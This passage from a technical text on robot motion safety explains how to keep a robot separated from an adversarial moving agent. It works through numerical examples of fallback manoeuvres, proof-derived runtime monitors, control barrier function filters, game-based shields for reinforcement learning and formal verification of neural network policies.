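Maintaining separation permanently requires only 18 cm more here than stopping at the edge of the minimum separation. But the robot needs free floor behind it to back away, and sensors that cover that floor. Mitsch and colleagues address limited vision with a variant called passive orientation safety, in which the robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see and must always be able to stop inside the area it has seen. A robot with a single forward camera cannot back away under that rule. Retreat only delays the loss of separation if the adversary is faster or the robot is in a dead end.

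A robot can also finish the last plan it verified. The dynamic window algorithm, for example, stays on the previous safe curve when it finds no admissible speed. Finishing the plan is better than braking when braking would stop the robot in a doorway or in the adversary's path. It also requires no new calculation, so it doesn't depend on a planner that may have failed.

The stored plan must be safe, though, against every motion the adversary could make, including motions that begin after the last observation. In the running example, the robot's planned position t seconds after that observation must be at least 1.0 + 0.6t metres from the adversary's observed position, which is 2.2 m at the end of a two-second plan. The plan must also end in a state from which another fallback works, such as standing still or retreating.

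For some robots, nobody can write down a good evasive manoeuvre by hand. Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy for robot arms with a fixed base. In one of their environments, balls fly at the robot from random directions, so standing still does not protect it and no state is permanently safe. They trained the backup policy from a wide range of starting states and rewarded it for keeping its distance from obstacles. They then trained a second policy for the actual task.

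Before each step, a simulator runs the task policy's action followed by N steps of the backup policy. If no collision occurs in the simulation, the robot takes that action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action, which continues the collision-free path from the previous simulation.

The arms learned a reaching task and a basketball task with a low risk of collision, and the method ran in real time on a real robot. This shows that learned evasion can work against moving obstacles. It is not a proof of separation, and the experiments did not involve a mobile robot. Kiemel and colleagues themselves list three ways in which a collision can still happen:

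- The robot starts in a state from which the backup policy fails.
- The simulation is too short, and the collision comes just after its last step.
- The obstacles do not move as they did in the simulation, for instance because the next ball comes from a different direction.

An adversary can deliberately cause the third case by choosing a motion that the simulation did not include. Kiemel and colleagues also tried a second network that estimates the risk of collision from earlier runs. It is much faster than simulating and can learn how obstacles usually move, but it adds its own errors, and the usual motion of obstacles is a poor predictor of how an adversary will move.

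A team could keep the learned backup policy and still have a guarantee by treating the policy's simulated path as a stored plan. The robot would use the path only if it passed the distance test for stored plans and ended in a state that a proof covers. The guarantee would not depend on how well the policy was trained, but the robot would be more cautious than necessary because a fixed path cannot adjust to what the adversary does next.

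A controller can also try several fallbacks in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a robot that finds no admissible action first makes a safe stop. It then tries to reverse to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then to plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally it asks a human to take over by remote control. This order suits a robot stuck while reaching into a shelf. If an adversary is approaching, stopping first loses separation that a retreat might have kept, and reversing along the old path may lead toward the adversary. A mobile robot should therefore retreat first if it has room, and otherwise stop.

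Calling a remote operator can hardly help maintain separation, because the operator would have to understand the scene and act within the 1.7 seconds that the adversary needs to cover a metre. The call is useful afterward, when the robot is standing still and somebody is blocking its way.

Zhong and colleagues ask developers to report both the collision rate and how often each fallback occurs, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. They also do not let their learned risk predictor overrule the fixed safety rules. This precaution seems well justified, since the predictor in the full system still missed 14 per cent of collisions in their simulated manipulation tasks.

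### Monitors that come out of the proof

A safety proof about a model holds for a real robot only while the robot's software and surroundings behave as the model allows. ModelPlex, a method Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, turns the proved model into a monitor, a set of conditions the robot can check in every cycle. The model itself is unsuitable for these checks because it contains differential equations and open choices such as "any velocity up to V_A". ModelPlex therefore reduces the question of whether the model permits a step to inequalities between the values before and after the step. KeYmaera X proves that any step satisfying these inequalities fits the model.

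Mitsch and colleagues give the monitor for passive safety in full. It requires the adversary's measured speed to be at most V_A, and the robot's decision to be one of three:

- full braking, with everything else unchanged;
- staying at rest without turning;
- accelerating along an arc that fits the current speed, with the gap above the distance in the formula.

If the network outputs a full-acceleration command at 1.0 m/s with a gap of 1.8 m, the command fails the third condition, which here requires 1.94 m, and the robot brakes. Retraining the network requires no new proof, because the monitor does not depend on how the network computes the command.

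A velocity command must first be converted to an acceleration. If the robot is driving at 1.0 m/s and the network commands 0.8 m/s, the robot can slow down at 0.4 m/s² over the period. The refined condition then requires a gap of 1.15 m, compared with 1.35 m if the robot holds its speed.

The same method can produce a monitor that compares successive observations to check that the world still fits the model. Suppose the adversary has moved 0.4 m in the half second since the last observation. Its speed was 0.8 m/s, above the model's limit of 0.6 m/s, so the robot starts its fallback. By then the adversary has already used up part of the margin. The distance of 1.35 m allows for an adversary moving at 0.6 m/s during one second of reacting and braking, and at 0.8 m/s it gets 0.2 m closer than planned. A team that expects such speeds should use a higher limit in the model from the start, because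 a monitor can detect the excess speed only after the adversary has gained the extra distance.

Measurement errors make this check harder to use. If each position is accurate to 5 cm, the speed calculated over half a second can be wrong by 0.2 m/s. An adversary moving at 0.5 m/s may then appear to break the limit, causing the robot to stop unnecessarily. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.8 m/s avoids these false alarms, but an adversary can then exceed the limit by up to 0.2 m/s, or 0.4 m/s in the worst case, without being detected.

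### Learning inside the proved limits

Since the monitor works with any controller, it can also protect a robot during training, when the network still makes many bad decisions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier framework of this kind, Justified Speculative Control. A reinforcement learner proposes an action, the monitor checks whether the proof permits it, and a fallback replaces it if not.

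Feng and colleagues show that the monitor and the fallback can both come from the same proved controller. This requires a proof that every state satisfying the invariant has at least one permitted action. Their simplest example is a train that must stop before a certain point. Like the robot approaching a wall, the train may accelerate only if one period of acceleration followed by full braking would still end before that point, and otherwise it brakes.

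A fixed monitor is often too cautious because a team that does not know a quantity exactly must assume its worst value. If the robot's brakes might deliver as little as 1 m/s², holding 1.0 m/s requires a gap of 1.90 m, compared with 1.35 m for brakes known to deliver 2 m/s². The proof in the 2025 work treats the bounds on unknown quantities as parameters, which the robot tightens while it runs. The proof must also show that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

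Suppose the robot measures its braking deceleration as 2.0 m/s², with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For the lower bound to have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, it must be 4.75 standard deviations below the measurement, at about 1.5 m/s². This bound reduces the required gap from 1.90 m to 1.52 m. Averaging 25 independent measurements cuts the standard deviation to a fifth, which raises the bound to about 1.9 m/s² and reduces the gap to 1.38 m.

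Each new bound uses part of a fixed safety budget ε. Once the budget is gone, the robot keeps the bounds it has. Feng and colleagues prove that an entire run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε if the environment fits the model. A learned policy may decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must not see the measured values first. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable readings, and the probabilities would no longer be correct. For the same reason, the robot may not reuse a measurement in a later cycle.

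The robot cannot learn the adversary's top speed in this way. As with Hu's estimates of an agent's type, the adversary could hold back at first, so the robot can learn only a lower limit on what it can do. Feng and colleagues come closest to this problem in a case study on aircraft. An intruder either follows the rules of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, or must be treated as adversarial. The controlled aircraft looks for evidence of compliance so that it can avoid drastic manoeuvres. The guarantee then depends on the intruder's type staying the same.

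The results for this case study, averaged over training runs of 400,000 steps and tests of 10,000 steps, were as follows.

| Aircraft controller | Crashes in training | Crashes in testing | Average return (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 987 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Monitor with fixed bounds | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Monitor with bounds learned at run time | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |

Learning the bounds recovered almost all the performance lost under the fixed monitor. In the three other case studies, two with trains and one with a robot looking for a bridge in the dark, the monitored learners did not crash either, and monitoring added at most 15 per cent to the computing time in training. The absence of crashes is good evidence that the software implements the theorem correctly, but it is little evidence about real aircraft or robots, because the simulations satisfied the proof's assumptions.

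## Filtering the network's velocity commands

A monitor that can only accept a command or brake will sometimes brake when a slight change of course would be enough. A safety filter can instead replace an unacceptable command with the closest acceptable one. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, the inequality given earlier for head-on motion extends to commands in any direction.

### The one-step condition

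Let d be the gap, n the unit vector pointing from the adversary to the robot, and u the commanded velocity, now a vector. The product n·u is the speed at which the command takes the robot directly away from the adversary. It is negative if the robot approaches. In a period of 0.5 s, the robot moves by 0.5 u and the adversary by some vector w that is at most 0.3 m long. The robot's new position relative to the adversary is

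d n + 0.5 u − w.

A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction. The component along n is d + 0.5 n·u − n·w, and n·w is at most 0.3, so the gap after one period is at least

d + 0.5 (n·u − 0.6).

This bound changes at a constant rate during the period. If it is at least 1.0 m at the start and the end, it is at least 1.0 m in between too. The filter therefore accepts u if

n·u ≥ 0.6 − (d − 1)/0.5.

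| Gap | Required n·u | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | at least 0.4 m/s | Retreat at 0.4 m/s or more |
| 1.3 m | at least 0 m/s | Stand still, move sideways or retreat |
| 2.0 m | at least −1.4 m/s | Anything, since its top speed is 1.0 m/s |

At gaps of 1.8 m or more, the filter never intervenes.

Write b for the right-hand side of the inequality. If n·u is less than b, the smallest correction adds the shortfall in the direction of n:

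u′ = u + (b − n·u) n.

Suppose the gap is 1.1 m and the network commands 0.6 m/s toward the adversary and 0.8 m/s sideways. The filter changes the 0.6 m/s toward the adversary to 0.4 m/s away from it and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged, so the robot can still get around. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to correct commands in thousands of parallel simulations, because it takes much less computation than running an optimizer at every step.

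The formula does not include the robot's top speed. If the network commands 1.0 m/s exactly sideways at a gap of 1.1 m, the corrected command has a speed of 1.08 m/s. A motor controller that scales the whole vector down to 1.0 m/s leaves a retreat of only 0.37 m/s, which violates the condition. The filter should keep the required 0.4 m/s of retreat and reduce the sideways part to 0.92 m/s.

The condition is also stricter than necessary because it leaves out the separation gained by moving sideways. The exact worst-case gap at the end of the period is ‖d n + 0.5 u‖ − 0.3. From a gap of 1.2 m, moving sideways at 1.0 m/s leaves √(1.2² + 0.5²) − 0.3 = 1.0 m, which just meets the requirement, but the filter still requires a retreat of 0.2 m/s. Engineers usually accept this extra strictness because a linear inequality makes the closest acceptable command easy to find.

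### A filter can run out of commands

Against the adversary at 0.6 m/s, the filter always has a command to offer, because the robot can retreat faster than the adversary approaches.

If the adversary can reach 1.5 m/s, the condition becomes n·u ≥ 1.5 − (d − 1)/0.5. At a gap of 1.25 m, it requires the robot to retreat at 1.0 m/s, which is the robot's top speed. If the adversary follows at full speed, the gap shrinks to 1.0 m half a second later, and the condition requires a retreat of 1.5 m/s. No command can then satisfy the condition, even though every earlier command did.

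The filter can even make the breach happen sooner. From a gap of 3 m, retreating at full speed delays the breach for four seconds. But at 3 m the filter permits any command, including full speed toward the adversary, and one period of that can reduce the gap to 1.75 m. The filter then lets the robot stand still for another period, which can reduce the gap to 1.0 m. At that point, only one second after the start, the filter rejects every command.

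A second adversary can cause the same problem even at 0.6 m/s. Suppose two adversaries are on opposite sides of the robot, each 1.3 m away. The robot can satisfy both conditions by standing still. Half a second later, both adversaries can be 1.0 m away, and the robot would have to retreat from each at 0.6 m/s, in opposite directions.

A filter that tests commands only one step ahead needs either a fallback for when no command passes, or a proof that every state it allows has a permitted command leading to another allowed state.

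### Control barrier functions

The continuous-time version of the filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. Let h(x) be a function of the state that is non-negative on some safe region, such as h = d − D. It is a control barrier function if every state in the region has at least one available command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

whatever the adversary does. Here α is a positive constant, and some definitions allow other increasing functions of h in place of αh. The permitted rate of decrease falls to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative. With α = 2 per second, a margin of 0.3 m is still at least 0.3 e^(−2t) m after t seconds.

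At run time, the filter finds the command u closest to the network's command u_net:

minimize ‖u − u_net‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h and the limits on u.

This is called a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. Each additional agent adds a constraint. With one agent and no speed limit, the correction formula above gives the solution.

In the running example, h = d − D changes at a rate of at least n·u − 0.6, so the constraint is n·u ≥ 0.6 − α (d − 1). With α = 2 per second, this is exactly the one-step condition. A larger α is unsafe for a robot that holds each command for half a second. With α = 5, the filter would let the robot approach at 0.9 m/s from a gap of 1.3 m, and the gap could shrink to 0.55 m by the end of the period.

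Yang and colleagues prove a bound for robots that set their velocity directly and act in discrete steps. If 0 < αT ≤ 1, then after k steps h is at least (1 − αT)^k times its starting value, minus an error term that vanishes as T shrinks. The error arises because the filter treats h as linear over each step. For the distance to a single agent, the linear estimate is never too high, so the running example needs no error term. If h is the distance to the nearest of several obstacles, the estimate can be too high, because a robot steering away from the nearest obstacle may run into another.

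The function d − D is not a control barrier function against the adversary at 1.5 m/s, because no command satisfies the inequality at a gap of 1.0 m. Solving the quadratic program in each cycle does not show in advance that such a gap exists, whether h is a formula or a trained network.

### Inertia and limited steering

If the robot has inertia, a command changes its acceleration, but the rate at which the gap changes depends on the robot's current velocity. In the earlier example of a robot driving at 1.0 m/s toward an approaching adversary 1.2 m away, h = d − D is falling at 1.6 m/s. With α = 2, h may fall at no more than 0.4 m/s, and no command can meet that limit immediately because acceleration takes time to change the velocity.

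The barrier h must therefore account for velocity. One way is to subtract from h the distance by which the gap will shrink before the robot can retreat as fast as the adversary approaches. In the head-on approach worked out for the retreat fallback, that distance is 0.73 m, so the barrier should reach zero at a gap of 1.73 m. Another way is to differentiate h a second time, so that acceleration appears, and constrain the result. Sah and colleagues note that with several obstacles, such constraints can become overcautious or impossible to satisfy together.

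If an adversary approaches from the side, the filter may command a sideways retreat, but a robot that steers like a car can move only along its heading. It therefore has to begin turning well before the gap shrinks to the minimum separation.

A collision cone filter keeps the robot's velocity relative to each obstacle outside the cone of relative velocities that would lead to contact if both agents held their course. Park, Kim and Panagou (2025), in *Beyond Collision Cones*, point out that the cone ignores distance and speed, so a slow approach from far away counts as unsafe, and the cones of several obstacles can cover every direction even when there is plenty of free space.

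Their alternative also considers the clearance c = √(d² − D²), where D is the combined radius of robot and obstacle. Let v be the relative speed, v_x its component along the line between the two agents (negative when they are closing) and v_y its sideways component. The barrier is

h = v_x + k₁ (c/v) v_y² + k₂ c,

with two positive constants k₁ and k₂. For agents heading straight at each other, v_y is zero, and h ≥ 0 means that the closing speed is at most k₂ c. The robot may thus approach quickly from a distance but must slow down as it gets nearer. Sideways motion raises h, since it carries the two past each other.

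Park and colleagues prove that their barrier is valid for a car-like robot with limited acceleration and steering, and their robot got through simulated crowds of up to 100 moving obstacles. However, they assume that every obstacle keeps its speed and direction, so their proof does not cover an adversary.

### A certificate for obstacles that manoeuvre

In September 2026, Sah and colleagues extended this barrier to obstacles that may accelerate and turn within known limits, and called the result AR-DPCBF. They show that the original barrier fails because the filter computes dh/dt as though the obstacle will hold its velocity. If the obstacle turns, the true h can fall faster than the constraint allows, even though the filter has chosen a command that satisfies the constraint by its own calculation. In one simulated run that ended in a collision, the filter satisfied its constraint in 92 per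 cent of control cycles, while the true rate broke the limit in 6.9 per cent of them.

The extension summarizes the obstacle's ability to manoeuvre as its capability κ, which is its largest acceleration plus the product of its top speed and its largest turning rate. In most of the simulations, κ = 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.98 m/s². The corresponding number for the robot is its authority, which is the smaller of the acceleration it can produce along its heading and the acceleration it can produce by steering at its minimum speed. For the simulated robot these are 5.0 and 1.40 m/s², so its authority is 1.40 m/s².

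In any state, the obstacle can lower dh/dt by at most κ times a factor that depends on the geometry. Sah and colleagues prove that the robot can raise dh/dt by at least its authority times the same factor. The factor cancels when the two effects are compared, and the game doesn't have to be solved on a grid. Their condition therefore requires, among other things, that the robot's authority exceed κ.

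The basic adversary of the running example fails this test because it can change direction instantly, which makes κ infinite. Even if it took half a second to reverse direction at 0.6 m/s, its average acceleration would be 2.4 m/s², well above 1.40 m/s².

### Shrinking the safe region

Sah and colleagues also shrink the region that counts as safe, because subtracting the obstacle's worst effect from dh/dt still lets the robot enter a state from which no command works, as it did against the adversary at 1.5 m/s. An obstacle at clearance c and relative speed v will arrive in about c/v seconds, and in that time it can change its velocity by up to κc/v. They subtract this amount, divided by a design constant γ, from the term k₂ c, and reduce the sideways term similarly.

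At a clearance of 6 m and a head-on closing speed of 2.5 m/s, the original barrier counts the state as safe, because with the simulations' value k₂ = 0.505 it permits closing speeds up to 3.03 m/s. The obstacle would take 2.4 seconds to arrive and can change its velocity by 2.35 m/s in that time. Accounting for that change with γ = 3 lowers the limit by 0.78 m/s to 2.25 m/s, so the state is outside the safe region.

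The theorem says that the robot stays inside the reduced region whatever the obstacle does, provided that several conditions hold:

- The limits on the obstacle's speed, acceleration and turning are correct.
- The robot never drives more slowly than a fixed minimum speed.
- Clearance and relative speed stay within a certain range.
- The robot's authority exceeds κ by a reserve that covers wheel slip and the way h changes when neither agent manoeuvres.
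- The quadratic program has a solution at every moment. The paper proves this only on the boundary of the safe region, and only for a single obstacle.

The minimum speed in the simulations is 1.0 m/s. Steering authority depends on the square of the speed, so at 0.5 m/s it would be only 0.35 m/s², and a robot at rest cannot steer at all. The minimum speed conflicts with braking to a standstill, the simplest fallback. The robot in the running example, whose top speed is 1.0 m/s, would always have to drive at full speed.

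An adversary can also escape the theorem's guarantee by driving alongside the robot at nearly the same velocity, which makes the relative speed v small. As v falls, κc/v grows, and with the simulations' values no certificate exists below about 0.65 m/s. The theorem no longer applies from then on, so it does not establish permanent separation from an arbitrary adversary.

The simulated robot also has much less reserve than required. With the paper's values, the allowance for wheel slip alone is at least 4.9 m/s². By the paper's bounds, the robot would need an authority of at least 5.9 m/s² against an obstacle with κ = 0.98, about four times its actual 1.40. Sah and colleagues check only that 0.98 is less than 1.40. They also sampled states on the boundary of the safe region with one adversary, and in every sampled state a robot with authority above κ could hold the barrier. That suggests the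 bounds are much stricter than necessary, but there is still no proof for the simulated system.

The theorem also assumes that the clearance c stays at D or more as long as h stays non-negative. The formula for h does not ensure this, because at c = 1.0 m it still permits a head-on closing speed of about 0.5 m/s.

### What happened in simulation

Sah and colleagues sent a car-like robot through a 62 by 24 m arena with 10 or 15 moving obstacles. In every control cycle, the obstacles nearest the robot became adversaries and chose the motion that lowered the barrier fastest at that moment. The others moved smoothly within the same limits. All controllers ran in the same scenarios.

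With 15 obstacles, none of them adversarial, the original barrier became negative in 54 per cent of trials, and the robot collided in 10 per cent. Ordinary manoeuvring was thus enough to invalidate the constant-velocity assumption. Both rates rose as more of the obstacles were adversarial.

The new barrier reduced both rates. The version that enforced it strictly did about as well as a filter that corrected only dh/dt, and its quadratic program often had no solution when there were several adversaries. Two softer versions did better. They enforce the original constraint and penalize violations of the adversarial one, so they have a solution whenever the original filter does. The best version applies the penalty before the adversarial margin runs out. In 600 paired trials with 15 obstacles, no new version lost the barrier in a trial where the original kept it, and the robot reached its goal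 more than 99 per cent of the time with every method.

These results are a good reason to take manoeuvres into account, but the softer versions give up the guarantee, and collisions still occurred. The simulated adversaries also only minimized the barrier's rate of change at each moment. An adversary that plans ahead, for instance by herding the robot toward other obstacles, could be more dangerous.

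### Estimating what the adversary can do

If κ is unknown, the robot can estimate it from recent observations. Sah and colleagues take the largest speed, acceleration and turning rate within a sliding window and add a margin for measurement noise. In simulations with this estimator, the barrier became negative in fewer than 17 per cent of trials and the robot collided in fewer than 7 per cent. With the original barrier, the figures were 93 and 43 per cent.

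The noise margin can be large because acceleration is calculated by dividing the difference between two speed measurements by a short time. With 50 observations taken 0.06 s apart, a standard error of only 0.01 m/s and a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent, the acceleration margin is 0.94 m/s². This takes two thirds of the simulated robot's control authority even before the obstacle manoeuvres. The 5 per cent also applies to each update of the estimate, and a robot that updates every 0.06 s makes 1,000 updates a minute.

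More seriously, the method assumes the obstacle has shown its full speed, acceleration and turning rate within each window. An adversary can hide its full capabilities, as it can against Hu's estimates of an agent's type, so a guarantee needs limits based on how the adversary is physically built. The estimator can then raise those limits if they prove too low.

Performance declined gradually when the simulated obstacles exceeded the limits assumed in the filter, which is reassuring for a team whose estimates of those limits are slightly wrong.

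### Shields computed from a discrete game

If the robot chooses from a short list of actions on a coarse map, a computer can solve the whole game between the robot and its adversary in advance and produce a shield, a table of which actions are safe in each state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes such tables. The user describes the states, the actions, any random effects such as slipping, and which moves belong to the adversary. For every action in every state, the program computes the risk, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes that action and then acts as safely as possible against the worst-case adversary.

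The shield permits an action if its risk is below a chosen threshold. It can hide unsafe actions before the network chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. If no action passes, a shield that hides actions leaves the least risky ones available. In the dead-end corridor discussed earlier, a shield with a threshold of zero would permit only moves to cells with a non-negative value V, and no such cells exist against an equally fast adversary.

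Pranger and Könighofer tested a threshold of zero in a small grid world where an adversary tries to catch a learning agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary. Without the shield, the agent did not learn to avoid the adversary well and was caught repeatedly throughout training.

A risk threshold above zero applies to each decision separately, so the risk can accumulate. If every action may carry a 1 per cent risk, the total over a hundred decisions can reach 63 per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a risk budget for the whole run. After each action, the expected remaining budget must not exceed the current one, even in the worst case.

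The shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also handles unknown probabilities. It estimates each one from samples, puts a confidence interval around it, and guards against an adversary that picks the worst values within the intervals. They prove that every policy the shield permits keeps the total risk below the limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. In their tests, shields that used the estimates without intervals often exceeded the limit when there was little data. Shields that used the intervals stayed within the limit, but they earned lower rewards with few samples, and in one environment no shield could be built from the smallest samples.

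This approach suits learning how often the robot's wheels slip, but not how a pursuer behaves, because a pursuer can hold back here too.

Table size limits all such methods, just as grid size limits the computation of V. Pranger and Könighofer say that their current software lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. A 20 m by 20 m floor divided into 10 cm cells has 40,000 cells, so a table of robot and adversary positions has 1.6 billion states, even without velocities. The real robot also moves continuously, so the discrete model must cover everything that can happen within a cell.

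### Errors in the measured position

Every filter so far relies on a measured gap. If the adversary's measured position can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the simplest remedy is to raise D to 1.2 m in the condition. At a measured gap of 1.3 m, the robot must then retreat at 0.4 m/s, whereas with perfect measurements it could stand still.

With this remedy, the filter can reject every available command even though the robot is still safe. If the true gap is 1.0 m and the measured gap is 0.8 m, the condition requires a retreat of 1.4 m/s, which no available command provides. Full retreat still works as a fallback. At a true gap of 1.0 m, an error of 0.2 m turns the measured direction by at most 11.5 degrees, so the gap grows by at least 0.19 m in the next period.

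Another option with a learned policy is to correct the network's inputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares the two approaches for small delivery drones with unreliable satellite positioning. Once a second, a trained network commands each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The drones should stay at least 100 m apart. In the simulation, an adversary shifts the reported positions by up to 60 m along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 m/s to make dangerous encounters look harmless.

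Both filters first compute the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the measurements. The action filter checks the network's command against a barrier function evaluated in that situation. The observation filter gives the situation to the network as input and uses whatever command the network returns.

The action filter made almost no difference. The observation filter reduced average violations of the 100 m limit from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode of about 65 aircraft. When positioning was perfect, however, it increased them from 0.02 to 0.08 because the network reacted to dangers that did not exist.

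Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The network had learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and the barrier, with its one-second horizon, interrupted them. They add that the barrier was designed by hand after training and was limited to three actions. As they gave closing speed more weight in the barrier, the action filter eventually performed worse than no filter.

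They also argue that only the action filter offers a formal guarantee independent of the network. That guarantee would be limited here, because the filter predicts the next second as though the other drone will hold its speed. An observation filter offers no guarantee unless the network itself is verified. A team can combine the two filters by giving the network the worst-case situation and then filtering its command with a condition that allows for the other agent's motion. The adversary in this study falsified positions, so the results provide little evidence about an adversary that steers toward the robot.

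### Training with the filter in place

A network trained without the filter may keep producing commands that the filter has to change. Yang and colleagues therefore switch the filter on during training. It corrects each unsafe command before the simulated robot carries it out, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The network thus learns to produce commands that need no correction.

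They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A network trained with the filter but without the penalty came to depend on the filter, and without it did worse than a network that had never had one. A network trained with both kept most of its safe behavior when the filter was removed. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles without a filter even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision.

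Removing the filter is a poor choice when separation must be guaranteed, although Yang and colleagues present the ability to remove it as an advantage because noisy measurements make filters hard to use on real robots. About 7 per cent of their runs without the filter failed, even with stationary obstacles. Their barrier also has no term for an obstacle's motion. At a gap of 1.0 m, it would let the robot in the running example stand still, and the adversary could come 0.3 m closer before the next command. The training method works equally well with a condition that includes the adversary's speed. If the filter then stays on, the network's remaining mistakes reduce efficiency somewhat but do not violate the minimum separation.

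## Checking the network's commands over all inputs

A team can also find out before deployment whether the network ever issues a command that the filter would have to correct.

### From a condition to a query

A query to a network verifier specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden output, as Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. An answer of SAT ("satisfiable") comes with an input in that range that produces the forbidden output, and UNSAT means that no such input exists.

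In the running example, the one-step condition asks for a speed away from the adversary of at least 2.6 − 2d. Let N(d) be the speed away from the adversary that the network commands at a gap of d metres. The query is:

is there a gap d ≥ 1 for which N(d) < 2.6 − 2d?

The search can stop at 1.8 m, because from there on the condition permits every speed the robot can reach.

Verifiers work best with linear constraints. The separation constraint is linear if the network receives the gap as an input and outputs a radial speed, along the line between the two agents, and a tangential speed, at right angles to it. Ordinary software then converts these speeds to map coordinates after the network has run. If the network instead outputs its velocity in map coordinates, u_x and u_y, the radial speed is n_x u_x + n_y u_y, where the direction n changes with the adversary's position. The constraint is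 then no longer linear, because it multiplies one varying quantity by another.

The condition does not restrict the tangential speed u_t, but the robot's top speed limits u_t and the radial speed u_r together. That limit is a circle, which is not linear either. A team can replace it with |u_r| + |u_t| ≤ 1, which is equivalent to four linear inequalities and keeps the command inside the circle.

The query also compares an output with an input. VNN-LIB, the standard format for such queries, did not support this well in its first version. Ladner and colleagues describe a workaround, used in a benchmark on taxiing aircraft, that adds a connection carrying the inputs to the output layer. Here the last layer would compute N(d) + 2d − 2.6, and the query would be whether the result can be negative. Version 2.0 of the format, released in 2026, can express more kinds of property directly.

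### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the policy

N(d) = 1 − 4 · ReLU(d − 1.1), clipped to [−1, 1].

It retreats at full speed up to a gap of 1.1 m, then eases off, and from 1.6 m it drives at the adversary at full speed. The clipping is a ReLU too, since the same policy is

N(d) = ReLU(2 − 4 · ReLU(d − 1.1)) − 1.

Each of the two units is either on (above zero) or off, which gives four cases. N is linear within each case, so checking it takes only school algebra.

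| Inner unit | Outer unit | Gaps | N(d) | Condition fails for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 1.0 to 1.1 m | 1 | No gap |
| On | On | 1.1 to 1.6 m | 5.4 − 4d | d above 1.4 m |
| On | Off | 1.6 m and more | −1 | d below 1.8 m |
| Off | Off | Impossible | – | – |

The policy therefore fails for exactly the gaps between 1.4 and 1.8 m. At 1.5 m, it approaches at 0.6 m/s, and if the adversary does the same, the next gap is 0.9 m. The worst case is a gap of 1.6 m, which can fall to 0.8 m.

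Suppose retraining produces 1 − ReLU(d − 1.5), clipped in the same way. Up to 1.5 m, this policy retreats at 1.0 m/s, and the condition requires at most 0.6 m/s. From 1.5 to 3.5 m, it commands 2.5 − d, which is above 2.6 − 2d for every gap larger than 0.1 m. Beyond 3.5 m, any command is acceptable. The policy therefore satisfies the condition for every d ≥ 1.

A query can also cover measurement error. The true gap d and the measured gap become separate inputs that differ by at most 0.2 m. The network receives the measured gap, while the condition still applies to the true one. The second policy still passes, provided the robot measures the adversary's direction correctly.

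The policy passes the check but is overly cautious. It keeps backing away until the gap is 2.5 m, although the condition allows it to stand still at 1.3 m.

Case splits also find faults that tests miss. The three-unit spike between 1.50 and 1.51 m adds only three more points where the policy's slope changes, and a verifier that checks every linear piece will find it.

### Bounds and branching

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Verifiers therefore bound the output, which can settle many cases at once.

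Intervals give the crudest bounds. For gaps from 1.0 to 3.5 m, the second policy's command lies between −1 and 1, and the condition requires as much as 0.6. Intervals alone cannot rule out a violation, because this check compares the lowest command, at 3.5 m, with the strictest requirement, at 1.0 m.

Linear bounds keep track of the gap. Over the same range, ReLU(d − 1.5) rises from 0 to 2. Its graph bends upward, so it never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, which is 0.8(d − 1). Hence

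N(d) ≥ 1 − 0.8(d − 1) = 1.8 − 0.8d.

This exceeds 2.6 − 2d by at least 1.2d − 0.8, which is 0.4 or more throughout the range, so the calculation covers every gap without a case split.

In a larger network, the verifier carries such lines from layer to layer, and each ReLU that could be on or off adds to the slack. If the final bound is too loose to decide the query, the verifier branches by dividing the input range or by fixing one ReLU as on and then as off, and it bounds each part separately.

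With the first policy, for example, no valid bound can prove the condition over the whole range from 1.0 to 1.8 m, because the condition fails for some gaps in it. The verifier therefore splits the range at 1.4 m. On the lower half, the line 0.75(d − 1) bounds ReLU(d − 1.1) from above, so N(d) ≥ 4 − 3d. This is at least the required 2.6 − 2d for every gap up to 1.4 m, so the lower half is safe. The verifier then tests the midpoint of the upper half, 1.6 m, where the command is −1 but the condition requires at least −0.6. This is a counterexample, so the verifier stops searching.

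The leading tools run this method on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, also tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and uses each split to tighten them. It settled 3,164 queries in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that tools combining linear bounds with branching performed best, as they had the year before.

### Why no method is fast on every network

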